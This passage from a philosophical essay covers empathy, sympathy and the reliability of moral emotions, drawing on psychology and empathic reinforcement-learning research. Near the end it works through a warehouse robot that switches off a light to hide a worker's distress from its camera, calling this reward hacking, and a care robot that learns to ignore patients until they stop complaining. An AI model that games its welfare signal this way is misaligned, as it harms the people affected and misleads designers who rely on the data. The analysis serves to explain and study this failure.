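However, the effect is doubtful. Maier and colleagues tried to repeat the study in 2024 and failed, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Whether the victim was identifiable explained almost none of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%. *The identifiable victim effect*, an earlier review of 41 studies, had found an average correlation of just 0.05, or about a quarter of one per cent of the variation. The effect was reliable mainly in particular conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of a single poor child. If the gap in giving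 is this small, the failure to correct it also means less than it seemed to.

Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people gave more to identified victims when they were in a bad mood, but not when they were in a good one. In most of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a victim made people feel more without making them willing to give more. *Compassion for all*, an analysis of crowdfunding campaigns on GoFundMe, reports that campaigns for larger groups of victims raised more money. The data can't fully capture how campaigns differ, but if compassion always faded as numbers grew, we would expect campaigns for larger groups to raise less.

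The evidence that people favour those they feel for is therefore stronger than the evidence that they neglect large numbers of people because no individual is identified.

### Bloom and Prinz against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that sharing other people's feelings is a poor guide to helping them. He compared empathy to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. Empathy is also insensitive to numbers. In one example, a vaccine makes a lovable girl very ill, but ending the vaccination programme would kill a dozen other children. We can feel for the girl and her family but not for the dozen, because nobody knows who they would be. Bloom added that empathy for victims can make people vengeful towards whoever they blame. He recommended careful reasoning together with compassion, by which he meant caring about people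 without feeling what they feel.

In 2011, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that moral judgments can arise without empathy, although he is a sentimentalist and thinks they express emotions. People condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim, and they resent wrongs done to themselves without taking anyone else's perspective. Prinz also thinks empathy motivates people weakly compared with anger or guilt, and that its biases make it unsafe to cultivate as the basis of morality.

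Kauppinen replies that these biases belong to raw empathy, which Hume and Smith never proposed to rely on. In his view, moral disapproval typically comes from sharing the reactions of the people affected, after gathering information and correcting for one's own position. In later work he calls this regulated empathy. Tax evasion is harder for him to explain, because people often condemn it without sharing anyone's reaction. Kauppinen treats such judgments as parasitic on judgments that do come from corrected empathy, much as a person can repeat a proof without having worked through it. This defends empathy as the source of the practice of moral judgment, and Prinz can accept that many individual judgments are made without it.

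Empathy can still be useful when an observer follows a rule to count everybody equally, because the rule does not specify how much the theft of a week's wages matters to the person who lost them. Imagining the loss from that person's position is one way to find out, though asking the person is often better. Empathy may also be hard to regulate. In the research on victim statements, telling people to take someone's perspective had no detectable effect on their empathy for the victim or the defendant.

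Another reply separates sharing a feeling from empathic concern. The British Psychological Society's *The psychology of altruism* describes caring as the direct cause of altruism and empathy as an indirect one, which helps mainly when it leads to caring. Bloom can agree, since what he calls compassion is much the same as caring. But Batson's team set out to produce empathic concern in the experiment with Sheri, and Batson defines it as a feeling for someone in need that includes sympathy, compassion and tenderness. The study therefore counts against compassion at least as much as against shared pain. Feeling for someone can also weaken the emotions Prinz prefers, since people in the study of the 90–10 division were less outraged when they felt for the wrongdoer.

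Concern for one person can also extend to the group that person belongs to. Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997), in *Empathy and Attitudes*, found that feeling empathy for a young woman with AIDS improved people's attitudes toward people with AIDS, and that empathy for a homeless man improved attitudes toward homeless people. However, better attitudes are not the same as fair treatment.

More recent evidence suggests that feeling and reasoning need not compete. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, compared 119 effective altruists, who try to give where the evidence says it will do most good, with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 ordinary adults. The effective altruists tended to reason better, and the organ donors were more empathic. The effective altruists reported giving away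 15.5% of their income and the organ donors 10.5%, both significantly more than the ordinary adults. Across the laboratory tasks, better reasoning and stronger empathy each predicted more impartial and effective helping, and the combination often predicted the most. These results count against the idea that strong empathy inevitably limits people's help to those close to them, though they are correlations and don't show that making someone more empathic would make them fairer.

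The last objection to Bloom is that impartial reasoning can only weigh the harms someone has noticed. If the observer never notices that the colleague has lost anything, giving her interests the same weight as the manager's will not help her. The problem is worse for a victim whom nobody likes, or one who has learned to hide distress. Bloom could correctly answer that people learn about many harms from reports and statistics, as with the children the vaccine protects, but someone first had to notice and record those harms. The objection shows that impartial reasoners need some sensitivity to other people's signals, but not that they need sympathy, since an observer can infer anger without sharing it.

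### Judging a refusal from the other person's position

*Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation* (Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin, 2019) models one benefit of judging from someone else's perspective. Simulated individuals repeatedly decide whether to help one another. Helping takes something from the helper but gives the recipient more. Many individuals help those with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones. Observers then update the potential helper's reputation, but they don't always agree, because they have seen different events and sometimes make mistakes.

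Suppose Ann refuses to help Carl because she has seen him cheat. Ben has not seen it and thinks well of Carl. If Ben judges from his own perspective, Ann has refused a good person, so he marks her as bad and later refuses to help her. Someone who thinks well of Ann then marks Ben as bad, and the refusals spread. If Ben instead considers how Carl looked to Ann, he sees that her refusal made sense, and the refusals don't spread. Radzvilavicius and colleagues call refusals like Ben's unjustified defection. They use *E*, for empathy, to denote the probability that an observer judges from the helper's perspective.

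The effect is large under a rule called stern judging, which gives a good reputation only to those who help the good and refuse the bad. Assume that everyone helps according to reputation, and that 2% of attempts to help and 2% of judgments go wrong. Solving the model's equations for these values gives the share of people whom others see as good:

- *E* = 1 (always the helper's perspective): about 96%
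- *E* = 0 (always the observer's own): 50%

At 50%, someone who never helps is as likely to have a good reputation as anyone else, so helping no longer brings an advantage and selfish strategies can take over. In simulations of 100 individuals, cooperation under this rule was close to zero without empathy and close to universal with it.

The result depends on the rule. Empathy makes no difference under a simpler rule that rewards every act of helping, no matter who receives it. If the rule also forgives any refusal to help a bad person, the model predicts that empathy will eventually die out.

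"Empathy" here also means much less than it does for Smith. The observer needs to know what Ann believes about Carl, but nobody has to feel anything. Ann's perspective is not impartial either. If she refuses Carl out of prejudice, an observer who adopts her view of him will excuse her. Smith's spectator would also ask whether her low opinion of Carl was justified.

Real people may not follow the rules that make the model work. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) asked people to judge everyday scenarios in which someone refuses to help a person who has behaved badly. In theory, cooperation is stable only if observers judge this refusal good. The participants withheld judgment, calling it neither good nor bad.

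## Whether a feeling can be a perception of right and wrong

Correcting a shared feeling for the effects of distance and friendship helps only if the feeling is evidence of right and wrong. Some philosophers think it is, and that it works much like sight. On their view, an observer can become aware of an injustice through his indignation at the manager, just as he sees that the colleague's face is red.

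### The perceptual theory of emotion

Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, argues that an emotion is an experience of its object as having a certain value. To fear a dog is to experience it as fearsome, and to feel disgust at a carcass is to experience it as disgusting. The experience can be wrong, but when it is right, the person perceives the value. Tappolet denies that this requires a judgment, or even the concept of the value. A toddler can see a jagged mountain without the concept "jagged", and can fear a dog without the concept of danger.

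According to Müller (2017), in *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes*, Sabine Döring and Robert Roberts have both modelled emotion on seeing something *as* something, the way people see an ambiguous drawing as a duck. In later work, Döring seems to make only the weaker claim that emotions can justify judgments the way perceptions do.

Applied to the meeting, the theory supports an argument with three premises:

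1. The observer's indignation presents what the manager did as unjust.
2. If an experience presents something as being so, the person who has it is justified in believing it, unless they have a reason to doubt it.
3. The observer has no reason to doubt his indignation.

He is therefore justified in believing that the manager acted unjustly. The second premise comes from a theory about ordinary perception. Someone who sees a red vase is justified in believing it is there without first proving that their eyes work, but they lose this justification if they learn that the room is full of holograms. Similarly, the observer loses his justification if he learns that his feeling came from his third coffee.

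Tappolet supports the first premise by listing similarities between emotions and sensory experiences. Both feel a certain way, arise without a decision, usually respond to something in the world, and can be correct or incorrect. Both vary by degree. Intense fear suits a furious bull, but not a mildly irritated cow.

Emotions also differ from sense perception. No sense organ detects danger or injustice, and people must see, remember or imagine something before they can have an emotion about it. Goals and upbringing also influence what people feel much more than they influence what people see. Tappolet replies that people perceive the position of their own limbs without an organ like the eye, and that perception in a broad sense is just awareness of things and their qualities. She would not mind if critics preferred to call emotions "quasi-perceptions".

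For emotions to justify moral beliefs as sight justifies beliefs about what we see, they must share whatever makes sight a source of justification, not just resemble it. Part of our confidence in sight comes from being able to check it, as when we measure a line that looks long. We have no similar instrument for injustice, so we can check one person's indignation only against other feelings and judgments.

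### Emotions that outlast beliefs

The visitors on the glass platform over the Grand Canyon stay afraid although they know they are safe. Tappolet thinks this supports her theory, because illusions persist in the same way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has measured them. If fear were a judgment, the visitors would be contradicting themselves.

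Bennett Helm and Michael Brady draw the opposite conclusion from such cases. We call it irrational to fear a spider we know is harmless, but not to see the lines as unequal. Brady argues that the fear wastes the person's attention by keeping it on something they have already judged harmless. Tappolet objects that this explanation doesn't work for all emotions. A bored filmgoer's attention drifts away from the film, and someone who feels slight disgust at a tiny bug in a salad hardly wastes any attention on it.

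Tappolet argues that we criticize people for their emotions, but not for what they see, because they can change their emotional dispositions over time, through therapy or by moving to different surroundings, but can't retrain their eyes this way. Telling someone to improve makes sense only if they can. This also gives us a reason to trust emotions less than sight. If upbringing shapes what people feel, a bad upbringing can teach them to feel disgust at interracial marriages, an example Kurth gives. Kurth also reports evidence that disgust resists correction, so some emotions may be harder to retrain than Tappolet's explanation requires.

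An emotion that persists despite a contrary belief can be more accurate than the belief. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, discusses Huckleberry Finn, who sincerely believes that he ought to turn in Jim, a friend who has escaped from slavery, but feels too guilty at the thought to do it. If Huck had trusted only his beliefs, he would have done something terrible. However, we recognise that his feeling was more accurate than his principles because we already know that slavery is wrong.

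### Emotions need reasons

Brady's second objection is that an emotion seems to invite a further request for reasons, whereas sight can bring such requests to an end. If someone says they find Sarah admirable because they admire her, we ask why they admire her. We don't ask people to justify seeing a vase as red.

Tappolet accepts that emotions need justification and attributes this to the nature of values. A dog is fearsome because of other facts about it, such as its sharp teeth and short temper, so it is natural to ask which of these facts a person who fears it is responding to. She adds that fear can give a person some initial justification even though further questions remain. An emotion can also be accurate before anyone has justified it, just as a belief can be true before anyone knows whether it is justified. This last point is correct, but it shows only that the emotion may be right,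 and the observer also needs a reason to think it is.

A related worry is that emotions may be redundant as evidence. *Why are emotions epistemically indispensable?* (2022) discusses a well-known example in which someone sees teenagers set a cat on fire for fun and feels indignant. Seeing what they are doing is enough to justify both the indignation and the judgment that they are acting viciously, so the indignation adds no further evidence.

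The paper accepts this but still argues that people need emotions to gain knowledge of some values. Emotions help people find the relevant evidence, connect it to a judgment, and understand the value. In the meeting, a new employee might notice that the colleague made the slides and that the manager said "my analysis", but not connect the two facts. Indignation could lead the employee to connect them. On this account, an emotion is more like a good habit of inference than an extra source of evidence, which seems to me the more defensible claim.

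### Whether the value comes first

Müller argues that emotions cannot make people aware of values, because they are responses to values that people have already grasped. He points out that it is odd to say that Sam is angry about Sally's remark, but not because it seems even remotely offensive to him. He concludes that the remark must first strike Sam as offensive, and that his anger is his way of acknowledging this. He also notes that it makes sense to ask for Sam's reasons for being angry, but not for his reasons for noticing something. If Müller is right, the observer notices the injustice before he feels indignant, so the first premise is mistaken in treating his indignation as the way he discovers it.

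Deonna and Teroni (2012) take a position between Müller's and Tappolet's. They agree with Müller that emotions respond to reasons, but they don't think a person has to recognise the value first. An emotion is justified if the facts the person is aware of amount to an instance of the value. Someone who sees the burning cat doesn't need to think "this is vicious" before becoming indignant. In later work they compare emotions to beliefs. Believing something means taking it as true, and being angry about something means taking it as offensive. The offensiveness is part of the attitude, not part of what the person perceives.

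A defender of the perceptual theory can reply that Sam's anger may itself be how the remark strikes him as offensive. Müller considers and rejects this reading, but he then has to explain what kind of awareness comes before the emotion. If it is a judgment, it is hard to see how infants could have emotions, and if it is a kind of feeling, the perceptual theorist can say they meant this feeling all along. Jonathan Mitchell argues that every account of this awareness so far has problems, and Müller (2021) responds to him. Massin agrees with Müller that the awareness comes first, and treats emotions as reactions to perceptions of value.

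All these theories need some trained sensitivity that leads people from ordinary facts to a fitting response. They disagree about whether the emotion is part of detecting right and wrong or follows from it. The observer's experience in the meeting does not settle this. He feels uneasy before he can say what is wrong, which suggests that the feeling comes first, but he may already have registered the slight without putting it into words.

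### Perceiving a wrong without emotion

Some philosophers think that people perceive right and wrong with much less help from emotion. McGrath (2004) argues in *Moral knowledge by perception* that if people have moral knowledge, they get at least some of it by perception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her later argument that judgments about particular cases are among our most basic moral evidence. Someone who sees a father hug his child may recognise that this hug is good before concluding that such hugs usually are.

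Audi holds that moral perception joins a person's moral sensibility to their ordinary perception of the facts that make an act right or wrong. The observer hears the manager's words, sees whose name is on the slides, and experiences the whole as an injustice. Audi says emotion may help him perceive the injustice or may result from perceiving it, but the perception and the indignation are different things.

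Critics object that wrongness has no visible appearance and cannot cause an experience the way a chair's colour seems to. Defenders reply that colour may cause experience less directly than this suggests. On one view, a chair's other physical properties cause people's experience of brown, yet people still learn that the chair is brown. A harder objection is that a reader can learn from a novel that slavery is wrong while seeing only printed words. Hutton thinks emotion explains both this case and everyday ones, whereas believers in moral perception need a second explanation. They can accept that, because they claim only that *some* moral beliefs come from perception.

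Preston Werner once argued that seeing an act as wrong feels different from merely seeing the same facts. As Hutton points out, Werner acknowledges that this argument doesn't rule out emotion as the source of the difference. In *Attentional Moral Perception*, Vance and Werner (2022) propose more modestly that people's attention tends to go to the facts that make acts right or wrong, such as someone wincing in pain. This doesn't require people to see the wrongness itself.

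The philosopher Lawrence Blum gave an example of how much attention matters. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train near a standing woman with heavy shopping bags. John sees the woman but pays her no particular attention, while Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. Joan has noticed a reason to offer her seat that John has missed, even though they might agree on every principle about offering seats.

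Iris Murdoch, a philosopher and novelist, thought that much of moral life consists in learning to attend to people properly. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) she describes a woman who finds her daughter-in-law common and noisy. The woman suspects that she is being snobbish and jealous, so she makes an effort to look again and comes to see the younger woman as fresh and spontaneous. The daughter-in-law's behavior hasn't changed. Murdoch called this kind of attention just and loving, so it involves feeling. The woman has to stop jealousy from directing her attention and let affection direct it instead. But affection can also mislead, and Murdoch's example is convincing partly because we assume that the second view is more accurate than the first.

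Hutton agrees that attention explains why some people notice what others miss, but he thinks it can't explain how they get from the facts to a moral conclusion. His main example is Tolstoy, who as a young man believed that human progress sometimes justified executions. Then he watched one in Paris, saw the head separate from the body, heard it fall into the box, and concluded that no theory could justify it. Tolstoy already knew how a guillotine worked, so paying closer attention to the facts should not have changed his mind. Hutton argues that Tolstoy's horror presented the execution as wrong, in conflict with his theory.

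He also suggests that emotion explains much of the attention. An emotion draws attention to its object, and what the person then notices can strengthen or weaken the emotion. Someone who starts to get angry at an insult may notice a wry smile, realise it was a friendly joke, and calm down. This role for feeling is the easiest for a rationalist to accept, because the person can still reason about what they have noticed.

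### Harm and wrong

Tolstoy's horror may have been a response to bloodshed rather than injustice. Hume felt pity and terror at the preparations for surgery, but he would have been mistaken to conclude that the surgeon was doing wrong. Sharing another person's pain through sympathy can show an observer that the person is suffering, and perhaps how badly, but not that anyone has wronged them.

Suppose a court fairly convicts a thief and sends him to prison. He is miserable, and a visitor who imagines being in his cell feels some of his misery. The visitor's feeling fits, because prison is bad for the thief, but the court has not treated him unjustly. Kurth gives a real example of compassion for someone who deserved his injuries. In 2018 a gunman killed 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh before the police shot and wounded him. Ari Mahler, a Jewish nurse at the hospital that received him,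 treated his wounds and said that he did so out of love. Mahler's compassion was a response to the man's injuries and did not imply that the police had been wrong to shoot him.

The opposite problem arises when a victim of injustice is content. Suppose a company pays a woman less than it pays men for the same work, and she doesn't mind because she has learned to expect less. An observer who comes to share her contentment will miss the injustice. If he imagines himself in her place, as Smith recommends, he may feel the resentment she lacks. But he will probably feel it only if he already thinks equal work deserves equal pay. His resentment then depends on a standard of fairness, so it can't by itself show that the standard is right.

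Smith knew that sharing someone's pain is not enough to perceive a wrong. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* he says that we feel some compassion for a murderer on the scaffold, but that we can't share any resentment the murderer might feel towards the judge. His impartial spectator comes closer to perceiving a wrong by sharing the victim's resentment, which, unlike pain, presents its object as an offence. But to decide whether to share someone's resentment, the spectator has to know why the person they resent acted, and perhaps what each of them was entitled to, which sympathy alone doesn't reveal.

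Suppose the observer in the meeting shares his colleague's distress so fully that he is 90% sure something has hurt her. If one in three such hurts comes from somebody's wrongdoing, the probability that someone's wrongdoing hurt her is 0.9 × 1/3, or 30%. Even if sharing her distress more vividly made him certain that she was hurt, that probability would rise only to 33%. To become much more confident, he has to find out who did the analysis and what the manager said about it.

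### Disgust in the laboratory

Psychologists have mostly asked whether feelings cause moral judgments, and have often used disgust to test this. Avramova and Inbar (2013), in *Emotion and moral judgment*, separate three claims that such experiments might support: that emotions follow from moral judgments, that they make existing condemnation harsher, and that they lead people to condemn acts they would otherwise consider morally neutral. The first is the least controversial, and rationalists can easily accept it.

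Disgust is useful for testing whether a feeling itself affects moral judgment because, unlike anger, it doesn't already include the thought that someone has done wrong. If anger at a theft makes people condemn it, that thought, which anger usually includes, may be responsible rather than the feeling. Disgust at a bad smell involves no such thought. In the best-known experiments, people judged other people's conduct more harshly near a bad smell, at a dirty desk or after a disgusting film.

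Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 studies of whether incidental disgust makes moral judgments harsher, 19 of them unpublished. On average, it made them slightly harsher (*d* = 0.11), which explains about 0.3% of the variation between people's judgments. The average effect was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers and journals had favoured positive results. A statistical correction for studies missing from the published results lowered their estimate to −0.01.

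Even the small measured effect of disgust on moral judgment may be an overestimate. Many experiments produced disgust by showing people someone else behaving disgustingly. Participants may have disapproved of that person, so these experiments didn't isolate the effect of the feeling. The hypnosis experiment, in which people felt disgust at an ordinary word, belongs to a mixed group of methods whose average effect was very small. Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to have a larger effect, which gave the theory some support.

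The most striking taste experiment did not replicate. In 2011 Kendall Eskine and colleagues gave 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink and found that the bitter one led to harsher moral judgments. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* reports 11 replications with 1,137 people in total. The pooled effects were smaller than the original, and none was clearly different from zero. In one analysis, people who had the bitter drink judged more harshly than those who had the neutral one but not more harshly than those who had the sweet one, although an effect of disgust should have appeared in both comparisons.

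There is also a little evidence for the strongest claim, that disgust can make neutral acts seem wrong. Across 13 studies, Landy and Goodwin found an effect of *d* = 0.21, but again found no significant effect in the unpublished ones.

People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.23 in data from 72,443 people. This link is much better established than the effect of a bad smell, but it doesn't show that disgust causes the harshness. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice other people's body odour or uncollected dog mess more often, and so feel disgust more often. Political conservatism may also contribute to both.

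These results count against the view that any passing flash of disgust can drive moral condemnation. They bear much less on the perceptual theory, which concerns the emotion a person feels in response to the act. Landy and Goodwin point out that anger or some other unmeasured reaction to the act could still have driven people's judgments. Large effects would have been awkward for Tappolet, because they would have shown that irrelevant feelings easily distort moral judgment. Small effects are mildly reassuring about reliability, but they don't show that relevant feelings are accurate.

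An experiment suggests that anger about one case can affect how people judge another, depending on whether they think justice was done in the first. Julie Goldberg and colleagues showed participants a video of a man beating a helpless teenager, then asked them about unrelated cases of carelessness. Participants' anger made them more punitive in the later cases if they believed the attacker had escaped punishment, but not if they believed the authorities had punished him.

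### Psychopathy, autism and brain damage

If people need feelings to make moral judgments, those who feel little guilt or compassion should judge badly. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves such callousness and, usually, impulsive and antisocial behaviour. In 1995 James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He asked them about moral violations, such as one child hitting another, and about breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people say hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but talking would be fine. The psychopaths drew less of a distinction, saying that both kinds of breach would still be wrong. Blair suspected they said this to seem reformed.

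In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed this incentive by telling 109 prisoners in advance how many of the listed acts were moral violations. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores sorted the acts about as well as the others. A 2018 review by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld also found only weak links between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment.

Rationalists can take this as evidence that people don't need much feeling to tell right from wrong. A sentimentalist can reply that psychopaths may know what others condemn the way a colour-blind person knows that ripe tomatoes are red. Asking people to sort acts into two lists can't distinguish that kind of knowledge from a judgment of one's own. The reply is reasonable, but it makes psychopathy a poor test of sentimentalism, because a psychopath's correct answers no longer count against the theory.

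The rationalist Joshua May argues that psychopathy is a poor test for another reason. Psychopaths also tend to be impulsive and easily distracted, and they learn slowly from punishment. If they do judge badly, poor reasoning could be the cause.

The evidence from autism is also ambiguous. Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others are thinking or feeling, but Blair found in 1996 that autistic children distinguished moral violations from breaches of convention. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett concluded in 2002 that moral agency depends more on a concern to do what there is reason to do than on empathy. Sentimentalists reply that people can have trouble recognising distress and still care about it. Autistic people are often upset by other people's suffering once they know of it, so Blair's finding does not show that moral judgment is possible without feeling.

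In another study of autism, published in 2011, Joseph Moran and colleagues told participants about people who harmed someone by accident, such as by serving a friend poison they believed was sugar, and people who tried to harm someone and failed. Unlike the comparison group, the 13 autistic adults did not reliably judge the failed attempts to be worse than the accidents. The sample was small, and autistic people differ a great deal from one another. Still, the result fits the idea that to recognise a wrong, and not only a harm, people need to understand what someone believed and intended, as well as who suffered.

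People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that mattered in the gambling experiments, are more willing than others to say it is acceptable to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Many researchers inferred that a feeling of aversion normally prevents this answer. But Avramova and Inbar point out that these patients give ordinary answers to many other questions about harm. The region is also involved in taking other people's perspectives and weighing outcomes, so the patients may lack something other than feeling. Watching an amusing video also makes people more willing to push the man, but feeling uplifted makes them less willing, so the effect doesn't come simply from replacing a bad feeling with a good one.

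### May's case and the sentimentalist reply

The experiments on incidental disgust support May's claim that emotion on its own has little influence on moral judgment. They didn't measure reasoning, so they can't show that it is the main influence, as he also believes. Landy and Goodwin say that their results are not direct evidence for rationalism.

A sentimentalist can also say that the important effects of emotion happen over years. Children may learn which acts are wrong partly through guilt, anger and sympathy, and then apply what they have learned without feeling much, as Smith thought adults do. An experiment that disgusts students with a drink for a few minutes couldn't test this. The brain injuries provide a little evidence. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal cortex was injured before they were 16 months old. Both reasoned poorly about moral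 questions, whereas people injured as adults usually keep their moral knowledge. But these are only two cases, and an early injury could have damaged the ability to learn from consequences as well as the emotions. May could accept that children need feelings to learn morality and still hold that adults judge by reasoning.

None of this research directly tests whether feelings *justify* moral judgments. Researchers would need to know how often people's moral emotions fit the acts they are about, which requires an independent way of telling which acts are wrong. They could use cases that almost everyone agrees about, but those are the cases where people least need their feelings to judge.

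Hutton offers a reason for optimism even if emotions aren't very accurate. Suppose a person feels indignant 100 times, and the indignation is fitting in 60 of those cases. She believes her feeling unless she notices a reason for doubt, such as tiredness or an old grudge. If she notices one in 35 of the 40 mistaken cases and in 5 of the 60 fitting ones, she ends up with 60 beliefs, of which 55 are true. About 92% of her beliefs are then true, although only 60% of her feelings were fitting.

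These numbers are also invented. The research on misattributed feelings shows that people often don't notice where a feeling came from. If she noticed a reason for doubt in only 10 of the 40 mistaken cases, 55 of her 85 beliefs would be true, or about 65%, and she would gain little by checking her feelings. She would also need a way to recognise mistakes that come from her upbringing, which may seem to her like clear perceptions of right and wrong.

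## Building another's feelings into what a machine learns to do

The observer in the meeting can ask whether his indignation fits what the manager did, but the designer of a machine must first decide whether anyone else's feelings will affect what the machine does. Researchers have mostly explored this with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, that depends on the results. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards the actions that bring it the most reward in the long run.

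An agent rewarded only for its task will be indifferent to everything else. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that vacuums the cat. Its designers could penalize harming cats, but they can't list in advance every way a robot might hurt someone. Some researchers have therefore tried to make the reward depend on the welfare of others in general.

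### Adding another's welfare to the reward

In the simplest version, the agent detects an affective signal, such as a cry or a frown, and estimates from it how well the other is doing. It then adds this estimate to its own reward:

U = (1 − β) × own reward + β × estimated reward of the other

The weight β ranges from 0, where the other does not count, to 1, where only the other counts. The agent picks the action with the highest U.

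Suppose a warehouse robot can take a shortcut (action A), which earns it 10 points but forces a worker to jump out of the way and leaves her 8 points worse off. It can also go the long way round (action B), which earns it 6 points and leaves her 1 point better off. At β = 0.2, A scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 and B scores 5, so the robot takes the shortcut. At β = 0.5, A scores 1 and B scores 3.5, so it goes the long way. The two actions tie when 10 − 18β = 6 − 5β, which gives a β of about 0.31.

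The choice of β depends on how the designers measure the worker's welfare. If they scored the same events as −16 and +2 for her, the robot would switch at a β of about 0.18. A β of 0.5 therefore gives her interests equal weight only if a point means as much for her as for the robot, and it is hard to say what that equivalence would mean.

### An action that hides the distress

Suppose the robot has a third option, C, in which it takes the same shortcut but first switches off the light so that its camera can't see the worker's face. She still loses 8 points, but the display reads 0.

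| Weight on the other (β) | A: shortcut | B: long way | C: shortcut, distress hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | −4.4 | 2 | 2 |

At β = 0.5 the robot now chooses C, although C harms the worker exactly as much as A does. A completely selfish robot gains nothing by switching off the light, because A already earns it 10, but C beats A whenever β is above 0. The term meant to protect the worker has given the robot a reason to hide her distress. Switching off the light would be worthwhile even if it reduced the robot's own reward by a point, since C would still score 4.5 at β = 0.5. Raising β solves the problem only above 0.8.

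Among thousands of attempts, the robot happens to block its camera, gets a higher score, and does it again. It can learn this without intending to deceive. AI safety researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It happens because training reinforces whatever improves the signal, and the signal is only a stand-in for the worker's welfare.

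Switching off a light is easy to notice, but a care robot might instead learn that patients eventually stop complaining if they get no response. The display would then improve because patients were hiding their distress, as some people learn to do in an office, and a designer who looked only at the data would think they were content.

The danger is easy to see in a system whose reward depends on a colour. Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, first let one simulated agent explore a grid alone. When the agent hit a dangerous object, its controls malfunctioned, so a command to go right moved it left. The program treated the mismatch between its expected and actual positions as "pain" and turned the agent red. The agent could perceive its own colour, and its network of simulated nerve cells strengthened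 connections between cells that fired close together in time, so it learned to associate red with the pain state.

Feng and colleagues then put a second agent in the danger zone that could not free itself. When the second agent hit the object and turned red, the first agent's pain cells fired too. The first agent eventually touched a switch that opened a passage, the second agent escaped and turned green, and the shared pain stopped. With this relief as its reward, the first agent learned the quickest route to the switch. Feng and colleagues based the task on an experiment in which rats learned to free trapped companions.

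The design is attractive because nobody had to tell the agent that rescue was good. But the agent perceived its companion's pain only through the colour. If it could have painted its companion green, that would have brought the same relief as a rescue. The simulation didn't offer that option, so it can't show whether the agent would have learned to help or to hide the problem.

### Imagining oneself in the other's place

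An agent can also estimate another's welfare without reading any display, by working out how it would itself fare in the other's position. This is close to Smith's account of sympathy, while the red companion is closer to Hume's.

Bussmann and colleagues built the best-known early version. It builds on deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The program constructs a picture of the grid with the robot and the other swapped, and calculates what that situation would be worth to the robot. It then takes a weighted average of this value and the robot's own expected future reward. Bussmann and colleagues call the weight selfishness, so their selfishness of 1 is a β of 0 here.

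In the first test, a robot shared a grid with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned a point for every step it stayed in working order, up to 500. When the two collided, one harmed the other. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often. Harming the cat also made them safer, because a harmed cat left the grid and nothing else there could hurt them. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat.

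In the second test, a robot and a human could collect nine batteries. The first battery each of them took was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. If the robot took all nine, the total would be 5.4 points, but if the two split them five and four, it would be 7.4. The split was most equal when the robot gave both sides the same weight. At a selfishness of 0.25, the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

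These were small demonstrations, and the programmers did much of the imagining for the robot by supplying the swapped picture, even when the cat was outside its view. The method also assumes that the other shares the robot's likes and dislikes. That is reasonable for collisions, but Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, which a cat would dislike.

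A more recent system builds on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, gave an agent 1 point for reaching a goal and took away 0.01 for each step. This task reward did not count rescues or broken vats. During training, though, the agent could fall into a vat and stay trapped until the attempt ended, which gave it some experience of being stuck. Its program added two terms to the reward. One rewarded improving a trapped person's situation, judged by the agent's own experience, and the other penalized lasting damage.

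In one layout where the trapped person was off the direct route, an agent with only the task reward never rescued them, while an agent with both extra terms did so 99.8% of the time. An agent with only the term against damage left people in the vats. In a simple version where nobody was trapped, the agent with both terms left 99.2% of the vats intact, but one with only the term for helping smashed nearly all of them because nothing discouraged it.

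Tong and colleagues also found that an agent can look kind by accident. In another layout, the agent with only the task reward "rescued" the person 98.7% of the time, because the vat was in its way. The earlier method from Bussmann and colleagues did well in layouts where the vat was near the shortest path but poorly where a rescue meant a detour. Tong and colleagues designed these tests around the conflicts their method handles, which gave it an advantage. Still, a detour is a good test of concern, because helping then delays the agent's own task.

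Their agent would also smash a vat to free someone who had climbed in to play hide-and-seek. It acts on what being in a vat was like for itself, and nothing the person does or expresses can correct it.

### Learning from people's reactions

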